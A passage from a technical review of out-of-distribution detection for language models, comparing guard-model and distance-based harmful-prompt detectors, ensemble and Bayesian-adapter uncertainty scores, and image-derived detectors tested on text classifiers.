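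The paper also overstates its margins. It reports a 37-fold improvement over the best baseline on OffensEval, but the baseline it uses is a guard model with a rate of 75.2%. Perspective has a lower rate of 51.7%, which reduces the improvement to about 26-fold. On Davidson, the improvement is only threefold.

A more serious problem is that the safe and harmful texts usually come from different sources. The safe ones are instructions to an assistant, while the OffensEval and Davidson texts are social media posts. A detector could separate them by genre alone, and would then flag a friendly post as readily as a hateful one. This would explain why T3 does worse on most of the sets whose harmful texts are also requests to an assistant. OR-Bench is the fairest comparison because its safe and harmful prompts belong to the same benchmark, and LlamaGuard has the lower rate on it.

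The same doubt applies to the multilingual tests. T3's AUROC stayed close to 0.98 in all 14 languages of one benchmark, which Ganguly and colleagues take as evidence that harm looks similar in every language. But the safe prompts for every language came from a single OpenAssistant collection, so a detector that flagged every Hindi prompt, harmful or not, could get a similar result.

The recall and coverage features are harder to use in deployment because they depend on the other prompts under test. Suppose a benchmark contains many similar harmful prompts about 0.1 apart, and the closest safe reference prompt is 0.5 away. The ball around each harmful prompt extends only to its nearest neighbours, so it contains no reference prompt and coverage is 0. If one of these prompts arrives among ordinary traffic, its nearest neighbours may be 0.6 away, so the ball contains the reference prompt and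 coverage is 1. The features therefore work best when harmful prompts arrive in groups. When Ganguly and colleagues removed these features, the reported error rates rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35% on the four test sets used for this comparison.

T3 also fails when the reference texts already contain what it should detect. Ganguly and colleagues tested it on pairs of assistant replies, treating the replies that human raters preferred as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. Some preferred replies included lists of profanities, and the preferred and rejected replies had a cosine similarity above 0.95. No method did much better than chance. But nearly every method was close to perfect when the reference texts were mathematics problems and the OOD texts concerned cooking or philosophy, which is closer to the task of keeping a shop's assistant to shopping.

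T3 adds little running time. Ganguly and colleagues built it into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and checked replies about every 20 tokens as the model wrote them. On an H200 GPU, this increased the time to generate 500 replies from 6.34 to 6.44 seconds (1.5%), and 5,000 replies from 38.0 to 40.3 seconds (6%). The model writing the replies had only 125 million parameters, fewer than the Qwen encoder alone. T3 checked finished replies in 60 to 156 milliseconds per batch of 8 to 64, while LlamaGuard took 0.7 to 2.7 seconds and couldn't handle the largest batch.

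### Scoring the prompt and the response together

In *PROOD*, Tint (2025) argues that detectors struggle with prompts that are obfuscated, dependent on context (such as "Carry on with the list from before") or harmless on the surface, because they usually assess the prompt alone. PROOD (prompt-response OOD detection) analyses the prompt and the model's response together. Tint reports that including the response makes detection more accurate for complex and adversarial prompts.

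The response is sometimes less informative than the prompt. In the tests by Hofmann and colleagues, AP-OOD did better on the inputs for summarisation (98.9 against 96.4) and on the outputs for translation (77.4 against 74.8). A stock reply can also remove the evidence that a prompt is unusual. If the shop's assistant answers both the landlord question and a request for a competitor's prices with "Sorry, I can only help with orders", the two replies have nearly the same representation, and only the prompts can be used to judge which request is stranger.

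## Estimating model uncertainty with several models

A distance score treats the model's parameters as fixed, but several parameter settings can fit the training data about equally well. The disagreement among their predictions, usually measured by mutual information, estimates model uncertainty and can serve as an OOD score.

Ideally, one would draw each model's parameters from p(θ | D), their distribution given the training data. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a large neural network, so every practical method uses a substitute.

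### Four substitutes

A *deep ensemble* is the most direct method. You train the same model several times on the same data, each time with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. You then run every input through all the trained models, average their probabilities and measure how much they disagree.

*Dropout sampling* needs only one model. Many networks train with dropout, which switches off random units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. If they leave it on, each run of the same input uses a different random part of the network, and the runs serve as the ensemble members. If the model never trained with dropout, the runs may differ only because the network wasn't trained to work with units missing.

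The other two methods use LoRA adapters. An *adapter ensemble* consists of several adapters for one frozen model, each trained from a different random seed. A *Bayesian adapter* is a single adapter with a probability distribution, usually a Gaussian, over its weights. The *Laplace approximation* centres this Gaussian on the trained weights and makes it wide in directions where the training loss hardly changes. *SWAG* records the weights at many points late in training and uses their average and covariance to define the Gaussian. To use a Bayesian adapter, the operator draws several sets of weights from the distribution and runs the input once with each.

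The table gives the resources needed for five predictions from a model with 7 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes. The adapters have rank 8 and modify two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers, so each adapter has about 4.2 million weights.

| Method | What to train | Memory for weights | Runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Five full models | 70 GB | 5 |
| Dropout sampling | One full model | 14 GB | 5 |
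| Adapter ensemble | Five adapters | 14.04 GB | 5 |
| Bayesian adapter | One adapter and its variances | 14.02 GB | 5 |

Adapters therefore reduce memory use but not computation. To generate text, each member must run once for every token, and members running in parallel need separate working memory.

The figure for the Bayesian adapter assumes one variance per weight. A full covariance matrix, which records how all the weights vary together, would have about 18 trillion entries (4.2 million squared). *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by writing the change to each weight matrix as a product ARB. The method computes A and B in advance, by default from the pretrained weights, and trains only the square matrix R. At rank 8, R has 64 entries, while an ordinary adapter for the same matrix has 65,536. The example model would then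 have 4,096 trainable weights and a full covariance matrix of about 17 million entries. Dubovik and colleagues found that a covariance of rank 2 was often enough.

A Bayesian adapter also needs a *prior*, an assumption about how large its weights are likely to be before training. People usually choose the prior by fine-tuning first and comparing the results. Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (*Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, 2026) estimate it before fine-tuning, from the pretrained model's errors on pairs of training examples. A single change to the weights would shift the answers to similar examples together, so correlated errors indicate how large that change should be. They also show that, to a good approximation, the prior affects the outputs only through the rank times σ⁴, where σ is the standard deviation of the adapter's weights. Raising the rank from 4 to 16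 without changing σ therefore quadruples the variance of each change to the model, unless the implementation rescales the update.

### From one label to a whole text

A generative model produces a list of probabilities at every token, rather than one per input as a classifier does. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) extends the ensemble calculation to generated text, for both individual tokens and whole sequences.

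At the token level, the calculation stays the same, with the whole vocabulary as the list of labels. At the sequence level, each possible text is a label, and its probability is the product of its token probabilities. The total entropy is then

H = −Σ P(y | x) ln P(y | x)

where the sum runs over every possible output y. The translation models in the paper had a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁹² different texts of just 20 tokens. Calculating the exact entropy would mean scoring all of them.

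One way to estimate an ensemble's uncertainty is to sample outputs from it, divide each output's −ln P by its length, and average the results, where P is the probability the ensemble assigns to the output. Another is to average the entropy of the next-token distribution at every position in the sampled outputs. The second estimate usually varies less when there are few samples, because it takes into account tokens that the ensemble could have produced but didn't. In their experiments, Malinin and Gales generated outputs with *beam search*, which keeps a handful of the most probable partial outputs at each step. They gave more weight to the more probable outputs.

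Mutual information is more awkward because an exact estimate requires sampling from each member separately. Averaging the token-level mutual information along the ensemble's own outputs is cheaper, but it doesn't converge to the exact value. Malinin and Gales therefore introduced *reverse mutual information* (RMI), which one can estimate from outputs that the ensemble has already produced:

RMI ≈ average over outputs and members of (1/L) ln [P_ensemble(y | x) / P_member(y | x)]

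Here L is the number of tokens in the output. Suppose two ensemble members score a two-token reply. Both give the first token a probability of 0.9, but one gives the second token 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. If the ensemble averages probabilities at each token, its probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5. The first token contributes nothing. The second contributes the average of ln(0.5/0.8) and ln(0.5/0.2), which is 0.223, so the RMI is 0.223/2, or about 0.112.

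### What the translation and speech tests found

Malinin and Gales trained ten English–German translation models from different random weights, and six speech recognisers on LibriSpeech, a set of recordings of people reading books aloud. The table shows AUROCs out of 100. The entropy column uses the probabilities of whole outputs, and every column comes from the same ensemble.

| Task | OOD inputs | Total entropy | Mutual information | RMI |
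|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Transcripts of read books | 74.1 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| Translation | English with shuffled tokens | 82.7 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| Translation | French text | 21.7 | 65.2 | 79.6 |
| Translation | German text | 34.9 | 76.1 | 89.2 |
| Speech | Harder LibriSpeech recordings | 76.3 | 76.6 | 76.1 |
| Speech | Recordings of meetings | 97.9 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Speech | French speech | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.8 |

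The translation models often copied French or German sentences into the output with high confidence. Total entropy was therefore lower for these sentences than for ordinary English news, although the models still disagreed with each other enough for RMI to detect many of them. Malinin and Gales confirmed that copying was the cause by making the models score an English sentence as the output for a German input. When the models could not copy, total entropy reached an AUROC of 98.9.

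Ensemble members trained separately sometimes still shared this fault. When Malinin and Gales gave German text to a similar ensemble of ten English–French models, mutual information scored 38.9, worse than chance, and RMI scored 67.8. The models had started from different random weights but had the same architecture and training data.

Measuring disagreement between models made little difference for speech recognition. Malinin and Gales suggest this is because a recording usually has only one correct transcript, and the audio also carries information about the speaker, the room and the language. A sentence can have many good translations, though, so total entropy includes a lot of data uncertainty, which mutual information largely removes.

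The results also depend on how the ensemble averages its members' probabilities. Averaging them token by token gave the 65.2 for mutual information on French text, while averaging the probabilities of whole outputs gave only 23.4.

These results help someone who already has an ensemble choose a score. They don't show whether the ensemble detects OOD inputs better than one of its members, because the entropy column also comes from the ensemble. The best score also depends on the purpose. For ranking English–German translations by quality, total entropy reached 45.8 and RMI 28.9, on a scale where 0 is a random order and 100 is a perfect one.

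### Several answers from one model

Sampling several answers from one language model is easier than building an ensemble, but the variation among those answers reflects only the probabilities that one model assigns to different answers. Because all the answers come from the same parameters, their variation can't show how those probabilities would change under another plausible setting of the parameters.

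*Semantic entropy* is a common measure of this variation. You sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy of the groups. Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant whether a kettle is still under warranty, and it gives ten differently worded answers, eight meaning "yes" and two meaning "no". Treating every wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of ln 10, or 2.303, while grouping by meaning gives 0.500. Other methods link the sampled answers in a graph instead of sorting them into groups.

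Grouping answers by meaning removes variation in wording, but the resulting entropy still mixes data uncertainty with other sources. It can be high because the question is ambiguous, because several answers are acceptable, or because the model has learned to spread its probability where its knowledge is poor. A customer who asks for a gift idea could get ten different, sensible suggestions, which gives a high semantic entropy for a familiar request. The BBC summariser described at the beginning could produce "All images are copyrighted" ten times for an unfamiliar article, and the semantic entropy would be zero.

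Separating the sources of uncertainty requires answers from several models and a record of which model gave each answer. Without that record, two models that always contradict each other look the same as two that each say "yes" half the time.

Comparing only the text that ensemble members produce can miss disagreement between them. Malinin and Gales tested a score that compares the members' translations. On French inputs, it had an AUROC of 46.8, compared with 79.6 for RMI. This is probably because members that copy the input sentence produce the same text, even if they give it different probabilities.

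### One parent, shared blind spots

Language-model ensembles usually consist of fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model. A simplified classifier shows why this is a problem. Suppose the pretrained model reduces each message to two numbers, x₁ for how much it concerns returning something and x₂ for how much it concerns housing. The logit for "returns" is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Every training message about a return has the representation (1, 0), so training determines w₁ closely and leaves w₂ loose. If the weights vary independently with variances of 0.01 and 1, then

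variance of the logit = 0.01x₁² + x₂²

A request to return a kettle, represented as (1, 0), has a variance of 0.01. If the pretrained model represents the question about the landlord's return to the flat as (1, 1), the variance is 1.01, and the sampled classifiers disagree about it. But if the model represents that question as (1, 0) too, its variance is 0.01. Adding classifiers can't separate two messages that have the same representation. Adapters can change the representation, but they all start from the same one and train on the same shopping messages, which provide little training signal for separating housing from shopping.

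Softmax can also hide disagreement between members. With two labels, if the members' logits vary by up to 1 in either direction around a probability of 0.5, their probabilities range from 0.27 to 0.73. Around a probability of 0.99, the same variation gives a range of only 0.973 to 0.996. The approximation by Kuśmierczyk and colleagues implies the same effect, because its variance for an output grows with the square of the output's sensitivity to the weights, and a probability close to 0 or 1 is not very sensitive. Confident mistakes are therefore among the hardest to detect with mutual information.

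Malinin and Gales varied the random starting weights because earlier comparisons had found that this worked better than other ways of building ensembles, and with far fewer members. This is hard to do with a large language model because each member would need its own pretraining. Some substitutes that need less compute seem to add little variety. In *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), an ordinary adapter and dropout sampling both answered 77.7% of OpenBookQA questions correctly, and an ensemble of checkpoints saved during training answered 78.2%. On law questions, which were further from the training data, the adapter scored 37.4%, dropout sampling 37.9% and the checkpoint ensemble 37.7%. Accuracy is only indirect evidence of variety, since members can make different mistakes and still average out to the same accuracy.

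Training members on different random subsets of the data, as Shen and colleagues did with images, varies the examples each member learns from. Using different pretrained models would go further by varying what the members learned before fine-tuning, but would make RMI harder to calculate, because models with different vocabularies split the same text into different tokens. None of these studies tests whether such a mixture of language models detects OOD inputs better than adapters on one model.

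### Two older tests on text

Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, compared methods in three languages. The English task was sorting voice commands, with unsupported commands as the OOD data. The Danish task was finding names in news text, with 109 tweets as OOD data. The Finnish task was labelling parts of speech, with OOD data from sources such as hospital records and poetry. The table includes LSTMs, an older kind of network that the researchers trained from scratch, and BERT, an early pretrained model.

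| Method | English | Danish | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LSTM | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| LSTM ensemble | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| BERT with dropout sampling | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| BERT with a single run | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

Each figure is the best AUROC among several uncertainty scores for that method. The ensemble beat a single LSTM by 0.04 to 0.10, but using a pretrained model made a much larger difference on Danish. Dropout sampling did not clearly improve on a single run of BERT. The dropout model's poor English result probably reflects a training problem, since it classified only 45% of familiar commands correctly, compared with 79% for the other BERT.

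In Ulmer and colleagues' tests, mutual information gave the best AUROC in only one case, the badly trained English BERT. In the sentences they examined token by token, most of the total uncertainty appeared to be data uncertainty. They also found that more training data could make the uncertainty of fine-tuned models less predictive of their errors on OOD text. They suggest that longer fine-tuning may make a model forget features that would have raised its uncertainty.

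In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) compared a translation ensemble with its individual members. They trained three English–Russian models on mostly formal text and tried to separate news from Reddit posts, which contained slang, profanity and poor punctuation. The average AUROC for a single model was 68.9 on the development set and 79.2 on the evaluation set. The ensemble scored 69.3 and 80.1, using three times the computation.

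This comparison doesn't test disagreement, because the score for both was the average negative log probability of five candidate translations. In another task from the same work, an ensemble of ten decision-tree models predicted rain and snow from weather data. There, disagreement, measured by RMI, had an AUROC of 83.7 on the evaluation set, while total uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the averaged prediction, had 66.8. Total uncertainty was again better for finding errors. The translation ensemble might have gained more with RMI, but the paper's translation results don't include it.

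### Bayesian adapters since 2025

Recent work on Bayesian adapters reports accuracy and calibration under shift more often than OOD detection. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compares several LoRA-based uncertainty methods on Llama 3.1 8B. One of them, C-LoRA, was 86.9% accurate on OpenBookQA, its training task, but 45.6% on chemistry and 40.4% on physics. Its *calibration error*, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 6.5 percentage points on OpenBookQA to 26.5 on chemistry and 30.3 on physics.

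Those figures are a reason not to take the confidence values literally on unfamiliar subjects, but detection only requires uncertainty to be higher on those subjects than on familiar ones. For example, a model might be 90% confident on familiar questions and 70% confident on unfamiliar ones, where its accuracy drops to 40%. That model is badly calibrated, but its confidence could still separate the two sets of questions.

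Kuśmierczyk and colleagues measured both calibration and OOD detection on RoBERTa-large. Their way of choosing the prior gave better calibration than a single set of trained weights, but they claim only that it was competitive at OOD detection. A Bayesian adapter would have to detect OOD inputs better than the output entropy of an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa does on the same inputs to justify the extra runs.

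### When the extra runs are worth it

The evidence doesn't support using an ensemble as the default detector for text. In direct comparisons, the gain in AUROC ranged from less than 0.01 for the English–Russian models to 0.10 for the Danish LSTMs, and the larger gains came from small networks trained from scratch. An operator could compute the likelihood ratio between a fine-tuned model and its pretrained parent, which takes one run of each model. A Mahalanobis score takes even less computation once the hidden representations are available. Both methods are worth testing first, on the same inputs as any proposed ensemble.

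Disagreement is most promising where one model is confidently wrong in a way that the others are not, as with the copied French sentences. It also makes sense for operators who already run several models to improve accuracy, since RMI then takes almost no extra computation. Malinin and Gales found that four to six translation models gave most of the improvement in translation quality that ten did, but they didn't report how many models OOD detection needs.

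An operator can measure disagreement between models on long replies without generating every reply several times. One model writes the reply, and each of the others scores the finished text in one run, which is much faster than generating it token by token. The operator can then compare the average losses that the different models give the reply. This misses disagreement about replies that the first model didn't write, but it takes little compute to check whether the models disagree more on unfamiliar requests before running a full ensemble.

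## How detectors built for other data perform on text

Many of the scores described so far come from work on image classifiers. Such a classifier usually trains on a single labelled dataset, takes pictures of one size, and chooses among ten to a thousand labels. Language models differ in ways that affect most detectors.

Text consists of tokens from a fixed list, so it can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. Texts also vary in length, from a ten-word headline to a film review of several hundred words, so a detector has to combine a varying number of token scores or vectors. A generative model chooses each token of a reply from a vocabulary that may contain more than 100,000 tokens. An open-ended assistant often has no class labels, which rules out methods that need a centre for each class. It is also trained on a broad corpus, so its hidden representations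 may separate texts about housing from texts about shopping even if nobody trained it to do that.

| Step in an image detector | What happens with text |
|---|---|
| Compute the top probability, entropy or energy from the class logits | Carries over to a text classifier. A generative model has a set of logits for every token, so the detector must combine them |
| Measure the distance to the hidden representations of training examples | Carries over after pooling the token vectors, but needs a stand-in if the training corpus is closed |
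| Cap large activations or drop weights before computing the logits | Runs unchanged on a text classifier, though settings chosen for images may not suit it |
| Average a quantity over all the labels | Works with ten labels. With a whole vocabulary, irrelevant tokens dominate the average |
| Change the input slightly along a gradient | Fails on tokens. It can run on their vectors, but these no longer represent a text |

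### Why a small nudge works on pixels but not on words

ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant introduced for images in 2017, has two steps, and only the first carries over to text. It first divides every logit by a large number T, such as 1,000, before applying the softmax. It then calculates how each pixel affects the top probability, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and runs the classifier again. The new top probability is the score. The method relies on this shift raising the top probability more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

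Dividing the logits by T works for any classifier. When T is large and there are K labels,

top probability ≈ (1/K) × [1 + (largest logit − average logit)/T]

so without the nudge, ODIN ranks inputs by the gap between the largest and the average logit. For the shop's classifier, logits of (4, 1, 0) have an average of 1.67 and a gap of 2.33. The same formula works poorly for a generative model, because the average over 100,000 tokens mostly reflects stray symbols and rare words that were never plausible continuations.

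The nudge can't be applied directly to token numbers. If "kettle" is number 31,562 in the vocabulary, there is no token 31,562.001, and token 31,563 could be any word. A detector could instead nudge the vector that the model looks up for each token, but the new vector would usually match no token, so the model would be processing something that no user could have typed. Replacing words with near-synonyms keeps the input readable, but it takes many trials and can change the meaning, as when swapping "refund" for "replacement" changes what a customer is asking for. Either version would need its own test of whether familiar texts gain more than unfamiliar ones.

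### Confidence and perplexity detect different shifts

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared two simple scores on 14 pairs of English datasets. For the first score, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa (110 million parameters) to classify the in-distribution texts and used its highest class probability. For the second, they fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to predict the words of the same texts and used its perplexity.

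They expected the two scores to detect different shifts. Suppose again that a text x splits into independent semantic features s and background features b, and that only s depends on the label y. Then

p(y | x) ∝ p(b) p(s | y) p(y) ∝ p(s | y) p(y)

The background term is the same for every label, so it cancels out, and an ideal classifier's confidence can't change when only the background does. Perplexity depends on both the topic and the background, so it can reflect a change of background, but ordinary variation in the background can also hide a change of topic.

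The results mostly fit this account. The table gives some of the AUROCs, which are out of 100 here and in the rest of this section.

| ID data | OOD data | Shift | Perplexity | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines in 5 categories | Headlines in 36 others | Semantic | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| Wikipedia texts in 4 classes | Texts in 10 others | Semantic | 75.4 | 88.8 |
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | Yelp reviews | Background | 98.7 | 57.5 |
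| IMDB (full film reviews) | Yelp reviews | Background | 77.9 | 67.1 |
| SNLI (inference) | MNLI (inference) | Background | 96.7 | 75.6 |
| RTE (inference) | SNLI | Background | 81.2 | 45.1 |
| MNLI | RTE | Background | 68.0 | 76.5 |

Perplexity detected out-of-distribution text better than confidence on 11 of the 12 background-shift pairs, while confidence did better on both semantic-shift pairs. The semantic result rests on only two pairs, and the two scores came from different models, so the differences may not be due to the scores alone.

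The score of 45.1 isn't necessarily a failure. The classifier trained on RTE correctly labeled 75.1% of RTE test examples and 82.0% of SNLI test examples, so higher confidence on the OOD data was justified.

Repeated phrases are easy for a language model to predict, so an attacker could use them to get past a detector based on perplexity. On MNLI pairs with "and true is true" added five times to each premise, perplexity's AUROC was 19.6, which means the padded texts usually scored as more familiar than the originals. The AUROC was 4.5 on a set of contradictions built by swapping one word for its antonym, which makes the two sentences nearly identical. Small changes were also hard to detect, with an AUROC of 43.9 when one word in each premise was misspelled.

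### Eight image detectors on a text classifier

In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) took eight detectors from work on images, not including ODIN, and tested them on RoBERTa classifiers. They trained each classifier five times and averaged the results. Every detector's score came from the same classifier, so differences in the results are due to how the detectors compute their scores.

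Besides the top probability, energy and nearest neighbours, the benchmark included five methods that this report hasn't yet described:

- *ReAct* caps unusually large activations before computing the energy.
- *DICE* keeps only the weights that contribute most to each class.
- *GradNorm* uses the size of the gradient in the last layer, which tends to be larger for familiar inputs.
- *KL-Matching* compares an input's class probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class.
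- *ViM* combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the hidden representation is.

The first four columns of the table use news headlines in seven categories as the ID data, and the last column uses IMDB film reviews.

| Detector | Other news topics | Tweets | Other languages | Scrambled headlines | IMDB against Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 74.2 | 74.8 | 95.1 | 59.0 | 76.0 |
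| Energy | 77.6 | 84.8 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 74.9 |
| ReAct | 77.5 | 84.5 | 98.7 | 60.0 | 75.3 |
| GradNorm | 77.2 | 81.8 | 97.8 | 60.5 | 66.2 |
| KL-Matching | 62.9 | 54.0 | 86.7 | 50.6 | 32.0 |
| DICE | 58.2 | 60.9 | 69.3 | 51.2 | 49.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.1 | 92.9 | 99.6 | 67.6 | 97.5 |
| ViM | 79.9 | 89.2 | 98.1 | 60.7 | 98.4 |

The last column supports the idea that a classifier's output discards the background. The top probability scores 76.0, while nearest neighbours score 97.5 using hidden representations from the same network. Those representations, taken shortly before the final step, still contain the information that a review concerns a restaurant rather than a film. Energy, ReAct and GradNorm beat the top probability on new topics but generally not on new backgrounds.

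Baran and colleagues made the scrambled headlines by mixing up the words of all the headlines in each familiar category. A person would immediately see that the results were nonsense, but no detector scored above 67.6. Baran and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned classifier still behaves much like one that counts words. A shop's detector might likewise accept "kettle my refund the ordered box Tuesday" as an ordinary message.

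ViM did badly when the classifier had trained on short texts and the OOD texts were long. With headlines as the ID data, it scored 90.6 on IMDB reviews, which average 231 words, while the classifier's top probability scored 96.6. DICE and KL-Matching were the weakest overall, but Baran and colleagues used the settings recommended in the original image papers and didn't tune them for text. The benchmark is therefore a fairer test of detectors copied over unchanged than of what each could do after tuning.

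### "Near perfect" on distant texts

In both comparisons, researchers fine-tuned the classifier before testing the detectors. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) used RoBERTa without fine-tuning and measured distances between its hidden representations. They called this method's out-of-domain detection near perfect. The table compares Mahalanobis distance in the original model with the same score after ordinary fine-tuning on the ID labels.

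| ID data | OOD data | Original model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | RTE (sentence pairs) | 100.0 | 94.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB (film reviews) | 99.0 | 96.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups | CLINC150 (assistant requests) | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| IMDB | SST-2 (film review sentences) | 99.6 | 89.3 |
| Headlines in some categories | Headlines in other categories | 55.0 | 87.7 |

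The near-perfect figures come from far-OOD tests. A forum post and a request to a voice assistant differ in topic, style and length, so a much simpler method may separate them. When Arora and colleagues trained a plain word-count model on examples of both datasets, it reached at least 96.7 on each of their background pairs. Because this model used OOD examples and RoBERTa's distances did not, the comparison shows only that the datasets are easy to tell apart.

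On new topics within one domain, Mahalanobis distance on the original model was barely better than chance. Nearest neighbours scored 81.6 on the original model and 92.5 after fine-tuning. The original model's distances may be enough for an operator who wants to detect recipes and poems sent to a shopping assistant. A fine-tuned model looks like the better choice for detecting when customers start asking about a product line the shop doesn't sell.

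Uppaal and colleagues also found that out-of-domain detection got worse as fine-tuning continued, while accuracy on the in-distribution labels rose. They suggest stopping fine-tuning early as a compromise between the two.

Even near-OOD figures vary a lot with the choice of categories. Arora, Baran and Uppaal all divided the same collection of HuffPost headlines into familiar and new categories, and their best scores were 78.9, 80.1 and 92.5. They chose different categories, so these scores can't be used to rank the methods.

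Liu and colleagues tested common detectors on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, about 60 to 600 times as many as RoBERTa has. They tested the models both unchanged and after generative fine-tuning, and simple cosine distance performed best. They attribute this to LLaMA's hidden representations being more evenly spread than those of the smaller BERT family. Detector rankings from RoBERTa may therefore not hold for larger generative models.

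LLaMA dates from 2023, but the gap between near and far OOD persists in the newer Llama3-8B. McNamara's corrected results for that model show it between other school science questions (near) and mathematics (far).

### Do these scores measure the wrong thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no adjustment will make uncertainty or distance scores reliable for out-of-distribution detection. A classifier's uncertainty measures how clearly one of the known labels fits, and a distance score measures how unusual the input's features are. Neither measures whether the input came from another distribution, so either score can be high for an in-distribution input or low for an out-of-distribution one.

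In one experiment, a network learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and was then shown dogs. Its task hadn't required it to learn anything that separates dogs from cats, so the two overlapped almost completely in its features. Mahalanobis distance scored 53.7. Uncertainty scores can make the opposite error and flag familiar inputs that fit several labels. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, show more than one object, and a classifier is rightly unsure which to name. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with pictures of unknown classes, uncertainty scores separated them with an AUROC of only about 60. The customer's question about a replacement for a returned kettle likewise fits several labels.

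To find out how much a better distance could help, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" for each of four ImageNet classifiers. Each oracle was a linear classifier trained on the features of both ID and OOD images, whereas ordinary detectors don't have the OOD features. On the hardest OOD set, the oracles still couldn't cleanly separate new ID images from new OOD images. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features.

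That goes a little too far, because a linear classifier isn't the best possible detector. If the ID points formed a small cluster and the OOD points formed a ring around it, no straight line would separate them, but distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. With hundreds of feature dimensions, a linear classifier can separate points in many more ways, so the oracle may still be close to the best possible detector. Earlier layers could also contain information that the final-layer features lack.

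In a second experiment, Li and colleagues found the main directions in which the ID and OOD features varied, kept the best 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, and computed Mahalanobis distance using only those. The AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one OOD set made detection worse on others, so an operator who doesn't know what kind of OOD data to expect can't choose them in advance.

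Irrelevant directions can make OOD inputs much harder to detect. Suppose ID inputs vary independently in 100 directions with a variance of 1 in each, and OOD inputs differ only by a shift of 3 in one direction. Squared Mahalanobis distance averages 100 for ID inputs and 109 for OOD inputs, but the ID values have a standard deviation of about 14, so the AUROC is only about 67. Measuring distance in only the shifted direction would raise the AUROC to about 97.

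### The usual remedies

Detection on images improved slowly with model size. With the top probability as the score, a ResNet-50 misclassified 77.4% of images from unknown ImageNet classes as familiar, compared with 56.2% for the largest vision model tested, which had pretrained on internet-scale data. For that larger model, the oracle still had an error of over 5%.

*Outlier exposure* trains a classifier to be uncertain on a collection of OOD examples. In a test on small photographs, it improved detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which didn't look much like those examples. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects in altered pictures. For a text classifier, this could mean detecting more off-topic messages but misclassifying more ordinary ones with unusual spelling.

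Adding an "anything else" label has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It recognised bottles and cans as something else but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

One objection to ensembles and Bayesian methods is that they rely on model uncertainty, which shrinks as in-distribution data accumulates. With unlimited data it would vanish, although out-of-distribution inputs would still exist. In one test, a Bayesian last layer became worse at detecting these inputs as its training set grew, and its performance approached that of a single model.

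The general form of this argument depends on the assumption that enough ID data determines every parameter. In the earlier example of a classifier with one feature for returns and one for housing, every ordinary return request has a housing value of zero, so a million more would leave the weight on housing as uncertain as before. Real features probably vary at least slightly in most directions, which would explain why uncertainty did shrink in the experiment.

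Li and colleagues also reject generative models as a general solution, because an input's probability under the ID distribution doesn't determine whether it came from another distribution. In their one-dimensional example, the ID and OOD data follow normal distributions centred on 0 and 2, both with a variance of 1. An accurate model of the ID data assigns −2 and 2 the same likelihood, which gives an AUROC of about 85. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, assigns steadily lower likelihoods to larger numbers, so it ranks them in the ideal order and reaches about 92.

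A probability model may also learn details that don't matter. Suppose a dataset has as many dogs as cats, but the dogs are split evenly among 1,000 breeds and the cats among ten. Each dog breed is then a hundredth as common as each cat breed, so a model that learns the breeds will rate every dog as more unusual than every cat. Similarly, if a shop sells thousands of products, perplexity can make a question about a rarely ordered saucepan look unusual.

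### How much of the critique applies to language models

Almost all of these experiments use images. The one text test used BART, an early pretrained model, fine-tuned on Multi-NLI, where the task is to classify how one sentence relates to another. With a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution texts, the detectors accepted between 95.0% and 95.7% of SNLI examples, depending on the score, while a random score would accept 95%. For QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, they accepted 82.6% to 88.4%.

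The SNLI result is weaker evidence for the critique than the QNLI result. SNLI has the same three labels as Multi-NLI and differs mainly in its source, image captions, so it is a covariate shift. In Arora and colleagues' study, the classifier trained on the same kind of data was right on 80.4% of SNLI examples, compared with 84.8% of its own, so confidence on such inputs is mostly justified. QNLI is a different task, and the classifier has no suitable label for it.

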